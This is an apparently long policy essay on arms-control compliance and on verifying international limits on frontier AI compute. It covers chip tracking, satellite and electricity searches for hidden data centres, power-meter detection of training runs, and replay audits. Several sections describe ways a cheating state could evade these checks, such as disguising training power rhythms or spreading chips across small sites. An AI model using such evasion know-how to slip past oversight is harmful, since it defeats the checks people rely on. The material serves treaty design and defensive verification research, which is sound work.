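Both countries gave up less than the count suggests, because they could still reach the same targets with missiles based on submarines, aircraft or their own territory. The treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race. These reasons help explain why he agreed, but similar ones existed in 1983, when the previous talks failed.

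By the 2000s Russia liked the treaty less, and in 2007 Putin complained that other countries were developing these missiles while Russia and the United States could not. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. Around 2008, according to American officials, Russia began testing the 9M729 cruise missile. The treaty allowed a country to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had used this rule as cover, flying the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test might look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

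The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia deployed the missile a few years later. Western officials thought Russia had about a hundred by early 2019. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km and accused the United States of its own violations, mainly over missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's joint commission never resolved the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues think governments should take such complaints to these commissions early and privately, because positions harden once an accusation is public.

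The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint about those launchers more plausible, though it didn't prove an earlier violation. Washington also had reasons to leave apart from Russian cheating. China had never been a party to the treaty, and American commanders had been pointing out that most of China's missiles would have violated it.

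A hundred missiles would not have changed the nuclear balance, yet this fairly small violation helped end a treaty that had worked for about twenty years. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles in regions where the United States had none, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. One had reportedly flown more than 1,200 km.

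### New START since February 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both met these limits by the 2018 deadline, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data. American intelligence still thought Russia stayed near the limits, though the State Department said it might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States reached this judgment without any inspections.

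NIPP (2026), a critical analysis from an American think tank, calls the treaty the worst since the Reagan years and argues that only the United States had to cut its deployed forces. The first data exchange, in 2011, partly supports this. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already under both limits, while the United States declared 1,800 and 882. But a limit can also stop a country from expanding its forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia loaded several types of missile with fewer warheads than they can carry to stay within the treaty, and it could now add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines.

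New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for a year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Trump wanted a new treaty, preferably including China. China refuses to join because it has far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia. It has more than 600, while they have over 5,000 each, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

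American policy has moved slightly towards expansion. Congress has funded the reopening of submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. But in August 2026 senior officials still wouldn't say whether the deployed force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

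So the two largest nuclear powers may still be observing limits that bind neither of them. But ten months is a short test, and some of the apparent restraint could simply reflect how long it takes to expand a force. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port, and that enlarging the land-based force would take longer. Crews could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but neither side has announced doing so.

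### Chemical stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors confirmed that all of it was destroyed. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline, mostly because destroying old nerve gas safely near people's homes is difficult. American inspectors and satellites could not have confirmed all this alone, since a full shell looks the same as an empty one from outside.

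Countries had reasons besides the Chemical Weapons Convention to destroy their stockpiles. Congress ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed in 1985, eight years before the United States signed the treaty. Gas is also much less useful against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and leaking munitions endanger their owners. The treaty probably mattered more for Russia, which was short of money in the 1990s and received foreign help to build its destruction plants.

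Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014. But its declaration was incomplete. Government forces were dropping chlorine on towns by April 2014, and international investigators later found that they had used sarin again in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the treaty's inspectorate said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

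Removing 1,300 tonnes still did some good, because the harm from chemical weapons grows with each attack. The sarin attack of April 2017 killed about 90 people, and the Syrian government could have carried out many more such attacks with its whole stockpile. The penalties were weak. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, and the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

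Russia cheated on a different scale. It had declared and destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, but it never declared a family of nerve agents called Novichok, although a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had publicly disclosed the work in 1992. In March 2018 Russian agents used one of these agents to poison a former spy in the English city of Salisbury, and it later killed a local woman. Russia denies the poisoning, as it denies using gas in Ukraine. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence said Russia's use of gas there had become widespread, and the Dutch defence minister cited a Ukrainian count of more than 9,000 incidents, mostly involving tear gas and similar irritants. Inspectors who checked stockpiles by the tonne could not have found a few grams of Novichok.

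The treaty's strongest tool against hidden stocks is the challenge inspection, but by 2025 no member had demanded one. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand one in return.

### What the statistics can add

Case histories show how a violation worked and sometimes what leaders wanted, but they can't show how often treaties restrain countries, because historians write mostly about dramatic successes and failures. Political scientists have tried to answer that question for the Non-Proliferation Treaty by comparing its members with countries outside it.

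The obvious comparison is misleading, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose there are 100 countries, 20 of which want the bomb, and that the treaty has no effect on anybody. Most of those with no interest join, since it costs them nothing, but only four of the 20 others do. Half of the countries that want the bomb then pursue it:

| | Countries | Want the bomb | Pursue it | Share pursuing it |
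|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 76 | 4 | 2 | 2.6% |
| Non-members | 24 | 16 | 8 | 33% |

Members seem less than a tenth as likely as nonmembers to pursue the bomb, even though the treaty has had no effect. Comparing only countries that want the bomb avoids wrongly crediting the treaty, because half of the members and half of the nonmembers in that group pursue it.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Nobody can observe directly whether a government wants the bomb, so they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, using its other characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that had similar scores. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports the result. In a given year, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons and a member had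 a 1.14% chance. That is a reduction of about 83%, or from 67 to 11 in every 1,000 country-years. (These aren't 67 separate programmes, since one that lasts ten years counts ten times.)

Fuhrmann and Lupu's method depends on how closely the paired countries match. A government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so some pairs may differ in whether they want it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can settle the question with this kind of data. Of 13 earlier and contemporary studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few countries have ever pursued the bomb that reclassifying one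 or two can change a result.

In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Jeffrey Kaplow looks at when members comply and argues that they are more likely to work on weapons when the treaty has recently failed to restrain others. This is useful evidence that the treaty restrains some members, because a country that never wanted the bomb should not care how well the treaty is working. It isn't conclusive, since a dangerous period in world politics could cause both the earlier failures and the later ones.

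George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states nearly always obey their treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues called the amount of change a treaty requires its "depth". States have more to gain from cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. Governments can therefore learn little from a good record under shallow treaties about how a deep one would fare.

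Their objection fits some of these treaties much better than others. The ban on biological weapons required nothing of the United States that Nixon hadn't already decided to do, and New START at first required no cuts from Russia. But the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty were deep. The naval powers scrapped dozens of ships, some half-built, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles that it had recently spent heavily on. Under both treaties, any large violation would have been easy to see, and the other side could have answered it by building more of the same weapons. These cases support the argument's second claim, that deep treaties need enforcement, more than its first, that states avoid such treaties.

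### Violations nobody found

All of this evidence leaves out cheating that remains secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted 14 years under the treaty before an insider defected. If such programmes had a 10% chance of being exposed each year, about 77% would be exposed within 14 years. If the yearly chance were 2%, only about a quarter would be exposed in that time. There are too few known cases to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

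Researchers can at least estimate how much hidden cheating would matter for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members have more reason than outsiders to hide a weapons programme, so the records probably make the treaty look more effective than it is. But the difference Fuhrmann and Lupu found between members and non-members would disappear only if historians had missed about five-sixths of the years in which members pursued the bomb and none of the years in which non-members did. That seems unlikely, because nuclear weapons require large plants. Over half a century, archives and defectors have also exposed many programmes that inspectors missed at the time.

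Nobody can make the same argument with much confidence about biological weapons. The known programmes were mostly large, and size made them easier to expose. Laboratories with 50 staff could be common and still be missing from the record.

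## Engineering estimates for verifying limits on AI

Like nuclear weapons, and unlike germ weapons, advanced AI currently needs large facilities. Companies train leading models on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Most proposals for an AI treaty therefore restrict compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two practical reasons for this choice: inspectors can measure compute, and only a few companies have much of it.

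A limit usually caps the number of operations, or single calculations, in one training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Parshall assumes that Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as the unit of AI computing capacity, performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about five months for a run of 10^26 operations.

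Under such an agreement, each state would declare its large data centres and what it had used them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

- The declarations are accurate.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No other large collection of chips exists.

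A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably pick the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of one data centre does little good if the state can easily hide a second.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think an agreement could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. With new chips under control, inspectors would have to find only the chips hidden before the agreement began.

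Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. They use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of these.

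The bound depends heavily on the last step, which is a judgement rather than a count. If nobody could trace any more chips, the bound would be 4.5 million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers 15% of the chips, though its researchers looked only for large facilities.

Even a bound of one million H100s would not be very reassuring by itself. At Parshall's assumed speed, a million could finish a 10^26 run in a day and a half, and 100,000 could finish it in two weeks. But a million H100s would draw about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a cheat would have trouble hiding the building that housed them, regardless of the sales records.

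### Looking for hidden data centres

Chips turn electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best clue to a data centre in overhead images. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

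Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier was tested on buildings that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they thought the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

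A cheat willing to wait two years could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run with about 2,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and could spread them across many small sites that exchange results over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

Parshall examined whether electricity records could reveal such sites in the United States. The smallest site he considered has 16 H100s, the most that the strictest draft agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, it uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. A house couldn't draw that much unnoticed. A business housing the chips on its own meter would also stand out, because the chips run day and night while most buildings use much less power when they are empty.

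Utilities have already looked for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average and passed their names to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility there compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers paid for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

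That comparison wouldn't catch a cheat who shares a larger company's meter, since the company pays for all the electricity. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, or the increase would be too obvious. About 235,000 American sites would be large enough to hide 16 H100s. If inspectors visited them at random, they would need the following number of visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one part of the network within two years:

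| Size of the secret run (operations) | Hidden sites with 16 H100s | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |

Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer sites, so a random inspection is less likely to reach one. If inspectors also have to allow for small sites inside much larger businesses, Parshall's figures rise to about 6,700 inspections a year for a 10^26 run and 40,000 for a 10^25 run. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

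These estimates assume that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit a site that is hiding them, that the meter readings are accurate, and that the cheat has no private power supply. Those assumptions are reasonable when the American government is looking for an American company, but poor when one government is looking for another's secret project. A state that cheats controls its own utilities and could put the chips on a military base with its own generators. Parshall's numbers are therefore better evidence of whether a state could enforce an agreement at home than of whether its rivals could check its compliance.

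### Checking what the declared chips do

A state could also cheat in plain sight, by training a forbidden model in a declared data centre while claiming to serve customers there. The simplest check is bookkeeping. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, calculate each customer's total as

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

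For instance, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, perform about 7 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 100 days. Cloud companies would report these totals to the American government twice a year.

Reporting could start soon, because the calculation relies on billing and usage records. But a customer with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 run long before the next report. Customers could also divide the work among several cloud companies, so those companies would probably need to share information. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably recognise a run split up to avoid the rules. These measures don't help if the cloud company itself is cheating.

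Inspectors would trust a power meter more if they installed it themselves. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces a much less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power data to test whether readings from a single meter on the whole building could be used to distinguish the two. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

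They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The best one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. Even an imperfect meter could therefore greatly increase the compute needed to cheat.

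For the full-day test, Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which would still produce about one false alarm a day across 1,000 innocent data centres. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre with many chips. The method also detects the rhythm of training rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger a false alarm.

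A meter can't show which model the chips were training. To check this, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at intervals, then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a small prototype. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three violations, including a skipped update. An independent check then replayed a sample of the steps and rejected the run. Training took about six minutes and the check about two and a half, so inspectors at a leading company would have to sample a far smaller share of the steps. A cheat might also be able to fake records that pass a replay, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

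The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves, which could sign a digital record of every program they ran. Some AI chips already have security features of this kind. But the inspected state has physical control of the chips and may have designed them. Such features also have a poor track record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers later found that attackers could defeat a method for confirming that a remote computer is genuine and protected by secretly redirecting the connection to a compromised machine. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

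Inspectors could attach separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, so that they wouldn't have to rely on the chips themselves. Both sides could examine these devices in advance. But the best versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. The host would also worry that the devices were being used to spy on its models, the same problem Britain and Norway had with their warhead detector.

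### What a 6% error would mean

A limit could also apply to all of a company's research instead of to single training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log everything its chips do, including who started the work and which model and data it used. The company would then sort this work into categories such as serving customers, safety research and "capabilities" research, which makes AI more powerful. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then check them.

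Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. This figure is a forecast, since nobody has built the system. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

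Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the error is 6% of all the company's compute, and the agreement caps capabilities research at 15%. A company that exploited the whole error could devote 21% to this research. That is a substantial violation, but far below the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap. The agreement would still slow research, though less than intended.

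If the agreement instead has to prevent a single dangerous training run, a 6% error could be far too large. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than a month. Auditors would then need another way to find that run, such as power-meter readings or a report from an employee.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. In principle each layer could carry out all four checks by itself, so that one catches what another misses. They are at very different stages:

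| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | The violators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Ready to use | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | In use already | Other countries can't easily check its findings |
| Power meters and other sensors, with replays | Simulations and small prototypes | Imprecise, and somebody may fake the records |
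| Devices that record traffic between chips | Needs development | The best versions need new hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but probably not secure enough | Flaws may be permanent |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements to these layers, because a careful cheater could probably evade both. Chip accounting can start with the sales and ownership records that Epoch used, but tracking every chip would need a new system.

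The methods that are ready all depend on people. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 for its Gemini models. A formal programme could protect and reward employees who report violations, and let them meet inspectors regularly in person. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95%. With 20 people it would be only 18%, and a government would also choose those 20 carefully. As AI does more of the work of developing AI, such small teams become more realistic, although people are still needed to build the data centre and repair the chips.

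For the same reason, the layers are less independent than they look. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 50% chance of exposing a project, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have an 88% chance. But a small, loyal team would defeat all three. In the worst case, where the three methods always fail together, the combined chance would still be 50%. Technical methods would add the most, because a power meter works equally well however loyal the staff are.

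Several groups are trying to put these methods into practice. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre and to fund research on verification. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' compute without those countries' help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first design for checking work in data centres whose owners don't trust the inspectors. The design still needs to be critiqued on paper before anyone tests a working version by attacking it.

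Governments would also need to agree on what happens after an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheat can dismiss real evidence as a malfunction if malfunctions are common, and that an agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. A data centre's operator might first have to explain an odd power reading, then show inspectors the records, and finally let them repeat the work.

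### The same capability for less compute

The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient ways to train models, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about six a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years.

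This soon defeats a fixed limit. The next table combines the sixfold rate with Parshall's assumptions about chip speed and hidden sites. It shows what a cheat would need to match today's 10^26 model with a secret run lasting two years, and how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding part of it:

| Year in which the run starts | Operations needed | H100s needed | Inspections a year |
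|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| In 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 330 | 16,000 |
| In 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 55 | 62,000 |
| In 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9 | 112,000 |

By the third year, nine H100s at a single site would be enough, and inspectors would have to visit nearly all of the 235,000 possible hosts over two years to be reasonably sure of finding them. Even the strictest draft agreement would not require the owner to register so few chips.

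The table may be too pessimistic. The sixfold figure is an estimate for the field as a whole, and some improvements may help large runs more than small ones. Parshall assumes a threefold improvement each year, at which rate matching the 10^26 model would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, four times as many as in the table. The cheat also has to learn the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. But even the slower rate would weaken a fixed limit within a few years.

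Higher limits would have the same problem. Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban runs above 10^27 operations and require a licence above 10^25. After just over two and a half years at the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^27 operations without needing a licence.

More efficient methods also make it harder for inspectors to infer from a model's performance how much computing power was used to train it. If a rival releases an impressive model, inspectors can't easily tell whether the rival used a hidden data centre or better algorithms.

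An agreement could limit what models can do instead of how much compute they take, and inspectors could test each declared model directly. This would address efficient models that companies declare, but not models that inspectors don't know exist, so inspectors would still need to look for hidden chips.

### Limiting research or lowering the threshold

The limit on training runs is eroding as research reduces the compute needed for training. Much of that research consists of experiments that need compute themselves, so one answer is to cap research compute, which would probably slow the erosion.

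In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs without also limiting research could even be dangerous. Researchers would keep improving their methods, building up a "software overhang" of unused progress. Capabilities might jump suddenly when the delay ended, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. Limiting research would avoid some of this, but it would require accounts of the kind Dean and Larsen propose. Otherwise, a company could continue the forbidden research on chips it had reported as serving customers.

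Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a disaster, and would use it to arrange something more durable. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo compare the cap with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. They slightly prefer the cap, which would slow progress immediately, but would ideally add the rule for its longer-term benefits.

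The effect of slower research on verification could be large. Parshall borrows an assumption that algorithms would improve by only 50% a year under a strict treaty, compared with 200% (a factor of three) today. The time until a single site with 16 H100s could match today's 10^26 run, by training for two years, depends on the rate as follows:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time before 16 H100s are enough |
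|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 12 years |

A research limit that achieved the lowest rate would therefore give governments several times as long to prepare. But the 50% figure is a guess about a treaty that doesn't exist, and research is harder to define than a training run. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as research, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that there are many borderline cases. Small experiments can also produce useful ideas, and once somebody publishes one, every hidden chip becomes more productive.

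Governments could instead lower the threshold each year to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten think the controls on declared data centres and new chips would still work fairly well, though at a higher cost, because inspectors already know where those chips are. The search for hidden chips would be weakened most. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a hundredth of that. At a sixfold yearly gain, the threshold would have to fall a hundredfold in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to search tens of thousands of ordinary buildings instead of a few hundred conspicuous ones, and eventually equipment that small businesses and universities own.

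The two policies work better together. With a sixfold yearly gain, the threshold has to fall by a factor of ten every 15 or 16 months. If a research limit reduced the gain to 50% a year, the same fall would take almost six years. During that time, some of the chips a state had hidden at the start would wear out, and if chip tracking worked, the state would have trouble replacing them.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and build defences before the same abilities become cheap. If the defences needed more time, governments could also limit chip production and perhaps the most expensive research experiments. Esvelt made the same argument for delay about pandemics, and it has the same limits here.

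## Would the leading AI states accept limits and keep to them?

Power meters and chip records are useful only in a country that lets inspectors install the meters and read both. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI, has agreed to limit how capable its AI can become. Whether they would accept a limit and keep to it depends on decisions that a few leaders have yet to make. The evidence consists of draft treaties, scenarios, experts' guesses and diplomats' statements, and is much weaker than seismologists' measurements of underground explosions. A draft treaty, for instance, can show that a ban is coherent without showing that any country would sign it.

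### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would stop AI progress until developers can continue safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes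 cheating easier to hide, and would enforce that ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

The limit on training is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making runs of the same size more capable. But a low limit is also easy to break. At the speed Parshall assumed for an H100, hidden chips would need the following times:

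| H100s outside monitoring | Time for 10^24 operations (the draft's limit) | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so a state might be able to break the limit in a day or two. One run of that size would do little harm, because it would probably produce a model weaker than some that already exist. A secret programme that carries out many runs and also improves its algorithms is a greater danger. The ban on research is therefore as important as the limit on training, but it is harder to check because inspectors can't count ideas.

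Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want worldwide enforcement, from sanctions and visa bans up to disrupting a project that refuses to stop. They expect most countries to follow if the two strongest agree.

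Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risks that governments tolerate from, say, nuclear power. A government that believed the 10% figure would have a strong reason to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, but they warn against waiting, because a treaty will be harder to verify once more companies can make the chips.

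### Slowing down in the open

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than within a few years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a July interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, defended the plan.

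Under Plan A, AI research continues at a slower pace, and companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Publishing lets outsiders check whether the research is safe and lets other companies and countries catch up, so no single group ends up in control. Each government regulates its own companies while other governments watch. The trained models and customers' conversations stay secret.

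A hidden project succeeds under MIRI's draft by passing a fixed limit, but under Plan A it has to overtake declared projects that are still advancing. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Its median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or roughly 100,000 chips by Epoch AI's count. Even if the agreement let declared projects spend only a tenth of their compute on research, they would still have about 20 times as much research compute as the secret project, so it could copy every published method and still fall behind.

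This argument is much weaker during a pause. In the scenario, the world stops AI development in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform the best human experts, and the pause can last indefinitely if nobody has learned to control anything stronger. Even a slow secret project could gain on the others during that time. It would make one year's normal progress in 20 years if it worked at a twentieth of the normal speed, or in five years if it worked at a fifth.

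Publishing the research would also speed up a secret project. One member of the team estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress if all the research were published, compared with 7% if auditors worked in isolation and told outsiders almost nothing. The same person estimates a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the declared ones or comes close enough to force them to act. Rodriguez and Cox, who write that a project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace", are therefore more confident than at least one member of the team behind the plan.

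### If the deal collapses

The team worries even more that the agreement will fall apart. It estimates a 50% chance that the agreement will break down or seriously weaken within ten years, equivalent to a risk of just under 7% a year. The member who gave the 20% figure thinks a collapse would turn out slightly better than a successful secret project, but not by enough to offset being two and a half times as likely.

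These numbers are guesses, though past treaties suggest they are not absurd. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 14 years and the INF Treaty 31, and both covered technologies that changed much more slowly than AI does.

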